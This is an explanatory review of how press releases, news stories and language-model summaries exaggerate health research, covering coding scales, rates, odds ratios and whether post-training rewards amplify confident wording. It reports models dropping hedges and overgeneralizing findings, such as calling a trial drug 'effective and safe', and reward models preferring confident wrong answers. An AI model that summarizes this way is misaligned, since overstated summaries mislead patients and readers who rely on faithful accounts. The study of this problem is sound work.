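# Exaggeration in press releases and science news, and whether language models inherited or exceed it

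## What counts as exaggeration when a study is retold

Exaggeration means claiming more for a study than its authors claimed in the paper. It matters most in health, where people may act on what they read. Most people read about studies in news stories rather than journal articles. Reporters often base these stories on press releases, the short announcements that universities and journals send to journalists. People also increasingly ask chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude to summarize research. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Each retelling rewords the finding, often in stronger terms.

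Much of the research on exaggeration by human writers builds on *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), which compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers they described and the 668 news stories that followed. Research on language models is newer. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model summaries with their source texts. Both studies found many exaggerated claims, but they counted different things as exaggeration.

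An invented study shows how the growth happens. A team asks adults aged 65 to 80 how often they garden and counts their falls over four years. The team assigns nobody to garden; it only watches, which makes the study observational. The abstract, the short summary at the head of the paper, reads:

> Among adults aged 65 to 80, weekly gardening was associated with a lower rate of falls.

A press officer wants a livelier verb:

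> Among adults aged 65 to 80, weekly gardening may have lowered the rate of falls.

A reporter, short of space, cuts two words:

> Among adults aged 65 to 80, weekly gardening lowered the rate of falls.

Then a reader pastes the story into a chatbot and asks for the main point:

> Among adults aged 65 to 80, weekly gardening lowers the rate of falls.

Each edit looks small but changes the claim. People who garden may have better balance to begin with, and people whose balance is getting worse may stop gardening. The abstract's wording allows for both possibilities, but the news story's wording excludes them. The chatbot then changes the tense, which turns a result about certain people over four years into a general fact about an age group.

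### Stronger than the paper, which may not mean false

Exaggeration is measured against the source paper, either the journal article or its abstract. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) measured what they call "message creep" beyond the article's text. They did not try to judge whether the articles were right, because experts would not agree.

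The definition compares two texts and does not test whether either is true, so a press release can copy an overclaiming paper word for word and count as faithful. Such papers are fairly common. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed observational studies in *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal. According to *Watch your language*, a 2022 study of veterinary research, 48% of the 60 papers reviewed used causal language throughout and another 20% used it inconsistently. Causal language in an observational paper is not always a mistake, but some of it surely is. Papers can also contain spin, which makes a trial's result look more favourable than its data show, and a faithful retelling repeats it.

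A retelling can also go beyond what the paper claims and still be true. Some journals restrict the wording authors can use. *JAMA*, for example, allows causal language only for randomized trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a 2025 review. The same review discusses a study of tooth decay in young children in Wenzhou, China, that listed sugary snacks as a "risk factor". A headline saying that sugary snacks rot children's teeth would be a stronger claim than that, but it would be correct.

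Sumner and colleagues defend the yardstick by arguing that pressure to publish leads most researchers to make the strongest claim they can justify in their papers, so any stronger claim is probably exaggerated. This is an assumption, though they found a surprising number of scientists willing to call their own press releases exaggerated. Peters and Chin-Yee argue instead that someone who asks only for a summary of a text wants that text's claims, so a broader claim is a fault in the summary even if it is true. Their argument works better for chatbots than for reporters, who are entitled to use other things they know.

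### The forms it takes

Researchers have studied causal wording more closely than any other form of exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues graded it on a seven-point scale and illustrated the top five levels with a made-up finding about wine and cancer. The wording below for the lowest two levels follows their pattern but is not theirs.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement | Researchers studied wine drinking and cancer |
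| 2 | Explicit statement of no relation | Drinking wine is not associated with cancer rates |
| 3 | Correlational | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates |
| 4 | Ambiguous | Drinking wine linked to cancer risk |
| 5 | Conditional causal | Drinking wine might increase cancer risk |
| 6 | Can cause | Drinking wine can increase cancer risk |
| 7 | Unconditionally causal | Drinking wine increases cancer risk |

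Coders compared the strongest statement in the title and first two sentences of a press release or news story with the strongest statement in the paper's abstract and discussion. They counted it as exaggeration if the release or story had a higher level than the paper. Level 1 allowed no comparison. On this scale, the gardening abstract is at level 3, the press release at 5, and the news story and chatbot summary at 7.

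Readers do not distinguish all seven levels. *How much are readers misled by headlines that imply correlational findings are causal?* (Fradera, 2017) describes experiments in which 71 people rated how far headlines implied that one thing caused another. A headline such as "Being breastfed makes children behave better" scored 75 or more out of 100. Versions with "is linked to" or "is associated with" scored around 50, and versions that added "may" or "might" to a causal verb scored about the same or lower. By that standard the gardening press release did not exaggerate, since its readers would infer no more causation than readers of the abstract. Readers of either might still infer some, because *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) reports that people read "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" as meaning that X causes Y.

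Later researchers often used coarser scales. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) sorted German medical news into five categories, and the 2019 trial *Claims of causality in health news* used only two, strongly causal and cautious.

Advice is harder to grade. Sumner and colleagues used four levels: no advice, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the reader (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the reader. If the gardening paper recommends nothing and the news story tells over-65s to take up gardening, the story has gone from the lowest level to the highest. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), who repeated the study on later press releases, acknowledge that their rule can wrongly count a caution as exaggeration. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease but gives no advice, and a press officer adds a warning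 not to overindulge, the warning counts as exaggeration even though it makes the message more cautious.

A retelling can make animal results seem to be about humans without saying anything false about people. Sumner and colleagues give the example "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby", which they code as implicitly human when the study used no humans. The motive is not always hype, since researchers and press officers told Bratton and colleagues that they sometimes didn't mention the animals to avoid identifying animal research facilities.

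A retelling can also exaggerate by dropping a caveat or a hedge. A caveat is an explicit statement of a study's limits. One news story in the 2014 sample, for example, included the caveat that its study "cannot say definitively that sugary drinks raise your blood pressure". A hedge is a word such as "may" or "suggests" inside the claim itself. Only cutting a hedge changes the claim's wording. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from one of Google's Gemini models. When the model paraphrased a claim that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, it changed "may be" to "is". Sumner's coders graded causal wording at the top of a story but looked for caveats throughout, so a story could count as exaggerated and still contain a caveat.

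Finally, a retelling can exaggerate by using generics, which are unquantified statements about a whole category. "Children like sweets" could mean some children, most or all. Peters and Chin-Yee quote a trial that found dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, better than placebo at controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes, at two stated weekly doses, over 26 weeks. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo comparison, and adds "safe", which was not in the quoted conclusion.

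People leave out which cases a finding covers too, even when writing about exaggeration. Fradera reports that 81% of news articles on correlational studies overstated cause. In the 2014 paper, the 81% applies only to stories whose press release had already overstated cause. The figure for all the stories was 39%.

### One sentence pair, three measures

Most of the evidence on people and models comes from three measures, one of which is the causal scale. Peters and Chin-Yee sort conclusions into restricted and generalized, counting a conclusion as generalized if it is a generic, is in the present tense or recommends an action. To measure certainty distortion, Belem and colleagues show a language model a source sentence and its rewrite, unlabelled and in both orders, and ask which one communicates its main finding more confidently. Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which the model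 picks either sentence as more confident, so it counts losses of certainty as well as gains.

The step from the gardening abstract ("was associated with a lower rate") to the press release ("may have lowered the rate") comes out differently on each:

| Measure | Abstract | Press release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scale | Level 3, correlational | Level 5, conditional causal | Exaggerated |
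| Generalized conclusion | Restricted | Restricted | No change |
| Certainty distortion | More certain | Less certain | Distorted, downward |

The last row is a prediction about the judging model, but a fairly safe one. When Belem and colleagues ranked source sentences by certainty, plain reports of observations ranked highest and interpretations hedged with "may" ranked lowest. A sentence reporting an observed association should therefore rate as more certain than one saying what may have caused it.

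Other edits affect the measures differently. Changing "lowered" to "lowers" keeps the causal level at 7 and probably barely changes the certainty, but it makes the conclusion generalized. In one of Belem's radiology examples, a heart outline that "appears" normal in size becomes a heart that "is" normal in size. The judging model scored that as a clear gain in certainty, but Sumner's scale doesn't apply because the sentence contains no causal claim.

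*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a news report on a paper that found a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and unhealthy dieting. The report changed fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and said the conversations "could" lead to eating disorders. This made the claim more general and more causal, but less certain. Across all the paper–news pairs in the study, causal strength rose in 14.2%, certainty in 33.0% and generality in 42.5%. The annotators often disagreed with one another, so these figures are less precise than the decimals suggest, but the threefold difference between causal strength and generality is hard to attribute to noise.

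The measured rate of exaggeration also depends on how much text is graded at once. Sumner's coders graded the opening of a press release or story, Peters and Chin-Yee graded whole summaries, in which one broad sentence is enough to count, and Belem's main experiments graded single sentences. The rate also depends on the threshold. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences in certainty, the rate for models' news-style rewrites fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. Subtracting one study's percentage for press releases from another's percentage for chatbots therefore doesn't show how much more the models exaggerate. A fair comparison needs human and model writing scored by the same measure, preferably on the same papers.

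Many of these studies report comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it, so a rate of 58% means odds of 58 to 42, or about 1.4. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. Sumner and colleagues found exaggerated advice in 58% of news stories when the press release had exaggerated its advice and in 17% when it had not. The rate is 3.4 times as high, but the odds ratio is 6.5. Peters and Chin-Yee describe an odds ratio of 4.85 between model and human summaries as "nearly five times more likely", which would be about right only if broad conclusions were rare. If 40% of the human summaries had contained one, the same odds ratio would mean that 76% of the model summaries did, which is not quite double.

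### How a model could pick up the habit

Developers build a chatbot's language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and so becomes able to imitate the kinds of writing in it, including news. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to answer questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards. Developers often train a separate reward model on the preference judgments to score new answers automatically, then train the assistant to give answers that score well. If the people judging tended to prefer confident answers, the reward model will tend to score such answers highly.

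Exaggeration could enter at either stage, or a model could be repeating what was already in the paper. Did models learn to exaggerate from people, and do they exaggerate more than people do?

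## Three explanations of why model summaries exaggerate

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may learn to exaggerate from human writing, and that post-training may reward exaggeration. Both could be true. Critics question the premise because the comparisons so far have not tested models against people doing the same job.

### Inheritance from human writing

Scientists and journalists often overgeneralize, and a model trained to imitate their writing could learn to do the same. In Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings*, Chin-Yee says "it's not surprising that models trained on these texts reproduce that pattern". In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, he points out that experts also draw conclusions about all people from Western samples. Clelland and Haigh, in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health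 Research*, cite a 2019 analysis by DeJesus and colleagues in which almost 90% of the sampled papers used a generic to summarize results in the title, highlights or abstract.

Peters and Chin-Yee liken models' exaggeration to the gender, racial and political biases that models absorb from text. They also note that the models drew broad conclusions at similar rates in repeated tests, which suggests a consistent tendency rather than chance. This is weak evidence that models inherited the tendency from their training text, since one that came from post-training would be just as stable.

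Belem and colleagues suggest two more specific explanations, both of which would trace the exaggeration to human text. The first is that models learn the conventions of each genre and apply them however certain the source is. Science journalists favour confident wording, radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt, and academics hedge by professional habit. This would explain why the models in their study changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often than that of scientific findings. It also fits the newspaper phrases, such as "Scientists have" and "discovered", that a Claude model and a Gemini model used when asked to write like a *New York Times* journalist. The second is that a general claim about the world may resemble sentences from pretraining, so the model has a familiar, firmer wording to fall back on, which it lacks for a remark about one patient's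 chest.

They also tested whether models strengthen claims they agree with. They asked each model for its view of each claim, compared the answers with the changes in certainty, and found no meaningful correlation. So if models do inherit exaggeration, they probably inherit ways of writing rather than opinions about particular findings.

Peters has doubts about inheritance. He told Utrecht University that many of the original articles had no problematic generalizations, but the summaries did. This suggests that models don't merely repeat what is in the paper, but they could still have inherited exaggeration from training text, because a model could apply a convention learned elsewhere to a careful paper, as a reporter does. His other point, that newer models generally did worse than older ones, is harder to explain by inheritance, since human science writing can't have changed enough in two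 years to account for it. However, newer models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, so they could be inheriting exaggeration from those models as well as from people.

### Amplification by post-training

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a second explanation, that the people who rate answers during post-training may prefer answers that sound confident and apply widely, and may mark down answers that hedge or give precise but complicated detail. For example, a statement that a diabetes drug is effective and safe seems useful to more people than a statement about two doses over 26 weeks. Belem and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training may favour answers that seem fluent, helpful and decisive over answers that preserve uncertainty.

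Amplification more easily explains the poor results of newer models, if their developers optimized them harder for helpfulness. Peters and Chin-Yee also argue that it explains why ChatGPT-4.5, then still a "research preview", overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This second argument is weak because a preview released as a chatbot has already been through post-training, and the finished Claude models did about as well or better.

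Research on reward models gives more direct support. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a reward model score the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data behind the reward model, hedges were slightly more common in the answers that raters rejected (5.02%) than in those they chose (4.47%). Emphatic phrases were also a little more common in the rejected answers, so the raters disliked hedges rather than favouring displays of certainty. That is enough to encourage exaggeration in summaries, because deleting "may" from a claim leaves a plain statement, the type that scored best.

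Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a standard benchmark at the time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer hedged, the reverse of what an ideal reward model would do. Hedging the correct answers also reduced the models' accuracy at picking them out, by 22.6% on average. Zhou and colleagues had already tested one of the five, so the study adds four new cases.

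Both studies of reward models tested them on question answering, where a hedge expresses the answerer's own doubt. Someone who asks for the capital of Vanuatu has some reason to prefer an answer without a hedge. In a summary, a hedge reports doubt expressed in the paper, so a good summary has to include it. Reward models may penalize both kinds of hedge, since the words are the same, but neither study tested them on summaries. The human preference data did include ratings of summaries, but the percentages above combine them with ratings of other kinds of text.

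Post-training can also add hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on preferences from an AI judge instead of human raters. Across three tests, the model's uses of "seems to" rose from 100 to 407, and "appears to" roughly doubled. So whether post-training adds or removes hedges depends on what the judge prefers.

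### How a reward raises the rate

A model that only imitates people gives a baseline for judging how much difference a reward could make. If people exaggerated in, for illustration, one retelling out of three, a model that chose each wording as often as they do would also exaggerate about one time in three.

If a high reward were the only goal of post-training, the model might drift into strange text that happened to score well, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

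> average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. *EXACT* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best solution:

> p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r/β) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, and r is that answer's reward. The starting model gives the answer with probability p₀, and the trained model gives it with probability p. Z is the number that makes the trained model's probabilities add up to 1. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r − β·log(p/p₀) must be the same for every answer. Solving for p gives the formula.

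*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the starting model supplying the prior probabilities (p₀) and the reward (r) acting as evidence. In these terms, inherited exaggeration would come from p₀, and any amplification would come from r.

Now compare an exaggerated summary with a faithful one. Z is the same for both and cancels out, so the odds of exaggeration are multiplied by exp(bonus/β), where the bonus is the extra reward for exaggerating. At the start the odds are one to two, or 0.5. A bonus equal to β multiplies them by about 2.72, giving odds of 1.36. The share of summaries that exaggerate rises from 33% to 58%. Other bonuses give other results:

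| Extra reward for exaggerating | Odds of exaggeration | Share of summaries that exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| −β (a penalty) | 0.18 | 16% |
| None | 0.50 | 33% |
| Half of β | 0.82 | 45% |
| β | 1.36 | 58% |
| Twice β | 3.69 | 79% |

A modest preference can therefore turn a minority habit into a majority one, but the effect depends on how often the starting model already used the wording. The bonus that raises 33% to 58% would raise 10% to 23%, and it would do nothing to a wording that the starting model never used. Inheritance and amplification are compatible, since human text could supply the habit and post-training could make it more common.

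*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical methods only approximate this objective, and a real reward model would not give every exaggerated summary the same bonus. Developers also usually train the base model on example answers before reinforcement learning. If people wrote those examples and exaggerated in them, the model would learn a human habit during post-training. So even if exaggeration first appeared after pretraining, that would not prove that rewards caused it.

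### Is there an excess to explain?

The third position is that nobody has shown that models exaggerate more than people would at the same task. Grawitch makes much of this case in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a commentary on Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared model summaries with abstracts from leading journals and with summaries that medical experts wrote for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Both kinds of human writing are unusually restrained. Researchers routinely go further in the discussion sections of their papers, where they are expected to say what their results might mean. In Grawitch's view, a summary falls between an abstract and a discussion, and readers want some interpretation from it. If so, some of what the coders counted as overgeneralization is interpretation that readers want.

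Peters and Chin-Yee concede part of this. Experts write *Journal Watch* for other experts, they acknowledge, and press officers and marketers may have stronger reasons to hype. Belem and colleagues found that models changed certainty more often than human news writers did, but they call this comparison uncontrolled because the journalists may have had different aims and more context than a model rewriting a single sentence.

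Another objection is that some of the changes the coders counted make no difference to readers. Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults 18 health headlines, each written in the present tense ("Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality"), in the past tense ("Recovered") or with "Some" at the start. On average, participants estimated that 54.2% of the people described would benefit when the headline was in the present tense, 55.0% when it was in the past tense and 50.0% when it began with "Some". The difference between the tenses was not statistically significant, yet Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from past to present as a broader claim.

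This is a good objection to counting tense, but it doesn't refute their results. The most common change they found in model summaries was from a quantified claim to a generic, and dropping "some" made readers expect wider benefits, though only by about four percentage points. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) give another reason to take generics seriously. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate research conclusions, and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Laypeople judged generics more generalizable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. A scientist might therefore read a model's generic as harmless shorthand while a patient takes it literally. However, this difference between readers doesn't show that a change of tense misleads anyone.

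Some of the exaggeration may come from shortening. Anyone who has to shorten a sentence may cut a hedge such as "the evidence suggests" first, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty. People working to the same word limit might do the same, in which case some of the models' apparent excess comes from the limit and not from the models. But shortening doesn't explain all of it, because in the same study, about 45–55% of several models' news-style rewrites within one word of the source's length still expressed more certainty than the source.

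Grawitch also tried the study's prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalization. One article is very little evidence, as Grawitch says, but the result is a reminder that the published rates were measured with particular models and prompts.

These objections weaken the estimates of how much more models exaggerate than people do, but they don't show that the two exaggerate equally. Showing that would require giving models and people the same papers, instructions and length limit, which nobody in this dispute has done.

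### What a comparison of rates cannot settle

Even if a fair comparison showed that models exaggerate more than the average human writer, they could still have learned all of it from people, because human writers differ so much. Imagine that experts exaggerate in 10% of their summaries, reporters in 30% of their stories and supplement sellers in 80% of their advertisements. A model that imitated the advertisements when asked for a lively summary would exaggerate far more than the average writer. Belem and colleagues conclude that models do more than reproduce the average distortion in human science news, but models could do so by imitating the people who exaggerate more than average.

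Equal rates would not prove inheritance either. In the calculation above, a bonus of β multiplies the odds by 2.72. The same bonus would raise a model that exaggerates in 16% of its summaries to 33%, the rate assumed for people. The match would be a coincidence, and nearly half of the trained model's rate would have been there before the reward. A model that exaggerated less than people could also have inherited their full rate and then lost some of it in post-training.

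How a chatbot selects its words also affects how often it exaggerates. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most probable next word, and at temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, it almost never does. If a model had only two possible summaries, one faithful and one exaggerated, greedy decoding would always produce the more probable one. The exaggerated summary would therefore never appear if its probability were 33% and always appear if it were 58%. Real models choose word by word among many options, so the effect is less stark, but a low temperature can still turn a common human habit into a nearly universal one without any reward for exaggerating. Studies of real models conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalized conclusions at temperature 0, whereas Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion, though they used different measures and mostly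 different models.

Tests that change one thing at a time are more informative. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it separates the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Two papers give some reason to expect a difference, at least in style, though neither measured exaggeration. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that a base model matched human English most closely, and *Narrative Flattening* (2026) found that post-training moved a model's fiction further from human style. Asking one model to write in several genres tests whether it follows the conventions of each. Giving people the model's exact assignment tests whether the model exaggerates more than they do.

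The table shows what the simplest version of each position predicts. The predictions in the amplification column depend on the assumption that the reward favours exaggeration. The last column gives the strongest sceptical prediction, that the excess will disappear under fair conditions.

| Test | Inheritance | Amplification | Excess is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model against its assistant | The base model already exaggerates about as much as the human genre it imitates | The assistant exaggerates more than the base model | No prediction about training stages; some differences may come from length or task |
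| Prompts for different genres | The rate follows the human rate for each genre: higher for news, lower for expert summaries | The rate exceeds the starting model's in every genre, by a similar odds ratio if the bonus is constant | People and models both change their rates with the genre |
| People and models with the same papers, instructions and length limit | Similar rates, if both write in the same genre | Models exaggerate more, unless they started out more cautious than people | Similar rates |
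| Lower temperature | Exaggeration falls if faithful wording is the most common in the genre, and rises if it is not | Exaggeration rises if rewards have made it the most likely wording | No fixed direction; the result may depend on the measure |

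## How often press releases and news go beyond the paper

Estimates of how often press releases and news stories exaggerate research start with a 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues. It covered all 462 press releases that the Russell Group, then 20 leading British research universities, issued in 2011 about published studies with possible relevance to human health. It also covered 668 related news stories from the national press, in print and online, with zero to ten stories per release.

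The coders graded advice and causal wording, and recorded whether texts about studies of animals, cells or computer simulations seemed to be about people. Coding one paper with its press release and news stories took three to four hours.

Second coders independently repeated 27% of the coding of papers and releases and 21% of the coding of news, and agreed with the first coders 91% of the time. The average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88. These figures average over several kinds of judgement, some easier than others. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, reanalysed the British data together with a Dutch sample and report that agreement on exaggeration alone was 89.5% for releases but only 75.4% for news stories. Sumner and colleagues ran simulations suggesting that 10% disagreement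 would not change their conclusions. Disagreement on news stories was about 25%, so the news rates are less reliable than the release rates.

### University releases and their news stories

Sumner and colleagues found exaggerated advice in 85 press releases, or 40% of the 213 cases in which the paper, the release or a news story gave advice. They found exaggerated causal claims in 60 of the 182 releases about observational studies (33%), and exaggerated conclusions about people in 38 of the 105 releases about studies of animals, cells or simulations (36%). As shares of all 462 releases, these are 18%, 13% and 8%. The share of releases with inflated claims ranged from 11% at one university to 50% at another.

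News stories exaggerated at similar rates overall (36% for advice, 39% for causal claims and 47% for conclusions about people), but much more often when the press release had exaggerated too. When a release exaggerated its causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was faithful (odds ratio 20). The two rates were 58% and 17% for advice (odds ratio 6.5), and 86% and 10% for conclusions about people (odds ratio 56).

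The ratio of 56 is the least certain of the three. It is based on 19 exaggerated releases and the 47 stories about them. Its 95% confidence interval, a rough guide to how much chance could have changed the result, runs from 15 to 211.

An odds ratio also doesn't show how much of the exaggerated news followed exaggerated releases, but the counts allow an estimate for causal claims. Of the 92 stories about exaggerated releases, 81% (about 75) were exaggerated, compared with 18% (about 30) of the 169 stories about faithful releases. So roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, and in the other three reporters went beyond a faithful one. Reporters also sometimes corrected exaggeration, since about a fifth of the stories about exaggerated releases did not repeat it.

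### Why this does not prove that releases cause exaggerated news

Sumner and colleagues only observed press releases and news stories, so saying that press releases cause exaggerated news would go beyond their 2014 paper. They point out that something in the original research paper could lead to exaggeration in both. For example, if a paper reports that wine drinkers get more cancer, a press officer may write that wine raises the risk of cancer, and a reporter who never opened the release may write the same thing.

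The method may also inflate the association. Coders compared each release and its news stories with the same paper, so if they graded the paper's claim a level too low, they could wrongly count both the release and all its stories as exaggerated.

Still, there is good evidence that reporters work from releases. Among the British stories that Bossema and colleagues examined, 88.6% contained a quotation, but only 7.5% contained an outside expert's quotation that was not in the release. Across the British and Dutch samples, the odds of an exaggerated causal claim were 2.6 times as high in stories without such a quotation. Outside experts may catch exaggeration, or reporters who have time to call an expert may also have time to read the paper.

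Sumner and colleagues conclude that press releases are probably the main source of exaggeration in the news, and that explanation fits this evidence better than the alternatives. But only an experiment that changes the releases could measure how much exaggeration would disappear if they were faithful to the papers. The researchers assign most of the responsibility to scientists rather than press officers, because scientists usually help draft a university's release and approve the final text.

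### Journals, and the universities again

In 2016 Sumner and colleagues applied the same coding to 534 press releases issued in 2011 by eight leading journals, including *The Lancet*, *The BMJ*, *Science* and *Nature*, and to 582 news stories. The journals exaggerated less than the universities did. Their releases exaggerated advice in 23% of cases (56 of 247), causal claims in 21% (35 of 164) and conclusions about people in 11% (of 112).

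In this comparison, journal releases contained less exaggeration than university releases, even though authors usually have less of a hand in them. This suggests that authors don't restrain press officers, as many scientists assume they do. The researchers suggest that journals may face less competition for attention and may have less reason to avoid mentioning animal research. The two sets of releases also described different papers, so the gap may partly reflect differences in what there was to exaggerate.

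Although the journals' releases were more careful, news stories about their observational studies exaggerated cause 38% of the time, almost exactly the rate for the universities. By the same rough calculation as before, about 45% of the exaggerated stories followed a faithful journal release, compared with about 30% in the university sample. Reporters may have added more exaggeration themselves, or they may have used a second release. Universities often publicize the same papers as the journals, so a story could match an exaggerated university release while the coders were comparing it with a faithful journal one.

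In 2019 Bratton and colleagues, including Sumner, repeated the university study with releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. They found 890 relevant releases from the same 20 universities and drew at most ten per university from each period, so that the busiest press offices wouldn't dominate. This left 348 releases. This time two researchers coded every text and settled disagreements by discussion.

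| Sample | Type of exaggeration | News rate when the release exaggerated | News rate when it did not | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12.4) |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal claims | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| Universities, 2011 | Conclusions about people | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 46% | 25% | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) |
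| Journals, 2011 | Causal claims | 80% | 26% | 10.9 (3.9 to 30.1) |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 49% | 60% | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.5) |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal claims | 82% | 16% | 23.7 (9.0 to 62.2) |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Conclusions about people | 72% | 9% | 26.5 (6.1 to 116) |

The result for causal claims replicated almost to the percentage point. Bratton and colleagues report that a Dutch study of 129 university press releases and 185 news stories from 2015 also found a strong association between exaggeration in the releases and exaggeration in the news. They also cite a German study of medical news in which 45% of headlines made a stronger causal claim than the journal article.

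The advice result did not replicate in the newer sample. Stories there were slightly less likely to exaggerate advice when the release had done so, though the confidence interval includes 1 and so allows for no association. Bratton and colleagues attribute this to their rule for coding advice, which can count a caution as exaggeration. The newer coding scheme also has three levels of advice instead of four, leaving out implicit advice, and only 74 of the 348 releases qualified for the analysis, compared with 213 of 462 before. In the journal sample, too, the association was weak, and about three-quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice followed releases without it. The rates for advice, which range from 23% to 51% across the three sets of releases, are therefore a poor baseline for judging language models.

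For conclusions about people drawn from animal studies, the pattern is consistent but the numbers are very small. Only one of the journclass="" journals' releases that exaggerated in this way received news coverage, so the researchers could not test the association. In the newer university sample, 21% of 117 releases exaggerated and 44% of those received coverage, so the odds ratio of 26.5 is based on about eleven exaggerated releases. The fall from 36% to 21% may be real, since many British institutions had meanwhile pledged to mention animal research in their releases.

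### Exaggeration that begins in the paper

All these rates are measured against the paper, so they don't count anything the paper itself overstated. Sumner and colleagues cite an earlier study of spin in 70 press releases about randomized trials and 41 related news stories. Spin included stressing a favourable subgroup and presenting a statistically non-significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well. Only four news stories contained spin that the journal abstract did not.

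The releases followed the abstracts nearly as closely. When an abstract's conclusion contained spin, 93% of the releases did too, compared with 17% when it did not. Of the 33 releases with spin, 26 described a paper whose abstract already had it. The study was observational like the others, but the authors wrote their abstracts before anyone publicized them, and press officers read abstracts. So some of the exaggeration that reaches the public must start with the authors.

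A review that Bossema and colleagues cite suggests something similar about causal claims. The reviewers examined the 50 health studies most shared online and compared the wording of both the papers and the media articles with the strength of the evidence, rather than comparing the articles with the papers. They found that 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles overstated the evidence for causation. Heavily shared studies are probably not typical, but in this group most of the overstatement was already in the papers.

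### Counting by machine

Hand coding is slow. Sumner and colleagues estimated that the work behind their 2016 dataset took about 700 full days. Later researchers trained software to do the coding, which allows much larger samples but leads to more mistakes in individual cases.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, started with 64,177 releases on EurekAlert, a website where universities and journals post news for reporters. They linked each release to its paper, and a classifier picked out observational studies whose abstracts had a separate conclusion. That left 16,431 pairs of papers and releases from 2008 to 2020.

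To grade the releases, the team labelled 2,076 sentences by hand as correlational, conditional causal ("may increase"), direct causal ("increases") or making no relevant claim. They trained a language model on these labels and ran it on the headline and first two sentences of each release. A similar model from their earlier work graded the papers' conclusions. A release counted as exaggerated if the paper's conclusion was purely correlational but the release's headline made a direct causal claim. If the headline made no relevant claim, the team used the first two sentences instead, requiring at least one to be direct causal and neither to be correlational or conditional causal.

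Of the 6,244 releases about papers with purely correlational conclusions, 1,391 (22%) exaggerated. The rate was 25.3% for universities and 16.7% for journals, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Hand coders had found a similar ratio for 2011, with rates of 33% and 21%. Universities exaggerated more by both methods, which have different weaknesses.

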